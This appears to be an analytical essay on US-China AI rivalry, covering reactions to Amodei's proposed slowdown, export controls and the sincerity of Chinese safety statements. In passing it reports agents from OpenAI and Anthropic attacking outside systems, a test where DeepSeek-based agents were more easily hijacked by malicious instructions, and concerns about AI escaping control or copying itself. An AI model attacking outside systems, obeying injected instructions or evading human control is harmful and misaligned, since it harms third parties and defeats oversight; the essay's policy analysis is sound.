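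Neither the directive nor the Chinese ban covers software that only recommends targets. The Political Declaration does cover such decision-support systems, but it is not legally binding. An early version also included a call for governments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 omitted it. Xi and Biden agreed on a similar principle a year later.

### How Beijing read the proposal to slow down

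The *Global Times* called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly credits the phrase to Xi. China's commerce ministry spoke of American "technological hegemony". Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) presents this remark as a reply to the essay, but The Korea Times describes it only as a response to American accusations about distillation, so the ministry may not have been judging Amodei's proposed slowdown.

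Chinese experts raised more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation but still tries to restrict its chips, computing power and models. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua observed that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan said that once people describe AI as deciding the future of civilization, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business.

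A shared slowdown can preserve China's lag behind the United States. If China trails by seven months and both countries agree to spend three extra months testing each new model, China still trails by seven months. If tighter chip controls then slow Chinese developers further, the lag grows, and the agreement stops them from hurrying to catch up. Beijing has some reason to think that this is the intention. Liang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, note that Anthropic presents two scenarios for 2028 and that the United States leads by 12 to 24 months in the one it wants, roughly two to three times today's lag.

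They also complain about the timing. Fudan University researchers point out that Anthropic published the scenarios on 14 May, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Beijing. In the same period a congressional committee advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

The best American reply is that a lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country that is one month ahead cannot spend six months on extra testing without losing its lead, but one that is 18 months ahead can. On this argument, chip controls make a slowdown possible, because without them American companies would race to stay in front. Amodei also denies that parity would be harmless. He thinks a Chinese lead could let an authoritarian government dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

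He adds that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies "are carefully preventing". This is the weakest part of his reply, because the best-documented cases of agents attacking outside systems come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amodei himself writes that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry. Chinese companies disclose too little to compare them with American ones.

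Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if Washington also denied China the chips for frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes talking about safety while "holding the line on export controls", and he welcomes the incident channel that the two governments announced in September. The Cold War gives his position some support, since Washington restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union and still signed arms control agreements with it. But the Soviet Union accepted the first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up in them, whereas China is still far from parity in computing power.

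Chip controls could also make an agreement harder to verify. ChinAI mentions the possibility of building checks into chips so that inspectors could see how a developer uses the chips. If the controls push China to use its own chips, China would have to agree to build in such checks, and Americans would have to trust that the checks worked.

Graylin compares the two countries to hunters. Together they can catch a stag that feeds them both for a month. Alone, each can catch a hare that lasts a week, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. If a month is four weeks, going after the stag yields more food on average when the chance that the other hunter will help is greater than one in four, so cooperation requires little trust. But the comparison assumes that neither hunter can catch the stag alone, and people who believe in a decisive advantage think the United States can.

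### Does China want only application, and America only the frontier?

Beijing's avoidance of Nvidia's H200 chips is the strongest evidence that it is not putting the race to AGI above all other goals. It has avoided them in order to develop its own industry, according to NDTV, and Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that China had bought none. A government that expected AGI to settle everything within two years would buy every good chip it could get, so Beijing's choice suggests that it expects a long contest. American technology companies, meanwhile, have committed hundreds of billions of dollars a year to AI, much of it for the computing power that frontier models need.

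But the contrast is exaggerated on both sides. CNAS points out that China's new five-year plan puts AI first among "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. DeepSeek and Z.AI openly pursue AGI. Chips are also scarce, so it is hard to tell what Chinese developers would do if they had enough of them.

The American government also wants AI to be widely applied. The White House's Action Plan treats slow adoption by large organizations as a main obstacle to benefiting from AI, a view similar to that of Chinese ministries. American companies also use less capable models when these are cheap enough. The coding company Cursor built one of its products on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the search company Perplexity offers the same model to its subscribers. Microsoft estimates that a larger share of people use AI in the United States than in China.

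The United States and China differ in emphasis, most clearly in what their governments say. The US government talks more about winning the AI race, while the Chinese government talks more about putting AI to use. Companies in both countries try to do both.

### Are Chinese warnings only tactics?

Some Americans suspect that Chinese officials talk about AI safety to win influence abroad or to slow the United States down. CNAS, which supplies much of the evidence for this view, argues that the Party treats AI as a tool of statecraft in every area of competition. It also cites a test in which agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, which is hard to reconcile with a serious interest in safety. That test, from September 2025, measured how easily an outsider could hijack an agent, which is a different problem from an agent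 escaping control by itself.

Official statements alone prove little. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of them, including a call for mankind to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI, an American research institute, wants an international agreement to halt the most dangerous AI, so it has a reason to look for encouraging quotations. A government can also make such a call without specifying who would control the button.

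The history of the concern is more persuasive. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), it began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, years before it could have been useful in talks with Washington. Chinese readers also take Western warnings seriously without being asked to by the government. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how a popular WeChat account summarized an earlier essay by Amodei within a day, faithfully and with evident respect for him. Researchers at Fudan University gave a sober account of an Anthropic proposal for a conditional pause. The hostile reception of his later essay in September was therefore at least partly a response to the chip controls in it.

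Chinese officials may also have a domestic motive for promising to keep AI under human control. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?*, some parents say they let their children use AI toys because they believe the government would not permit anything harmful. Officials may be making the promise to protect that confidence, a motive distinct from diplomacy or an expectation that machines will rebel.

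One of CNAS's own arguments suggests that Beijing's fear of losing control of AI is real. CNAS writes that the party-state "does not tolerate independent power centers". Such a party has good reason to worry about AI that stops following orders, and to make some sacrifices to prevent it. Beijing's draft export controls, which cover AI that can copy itself, also protect Chinese industry, but they burden Chinese AI companies more than a speech would.
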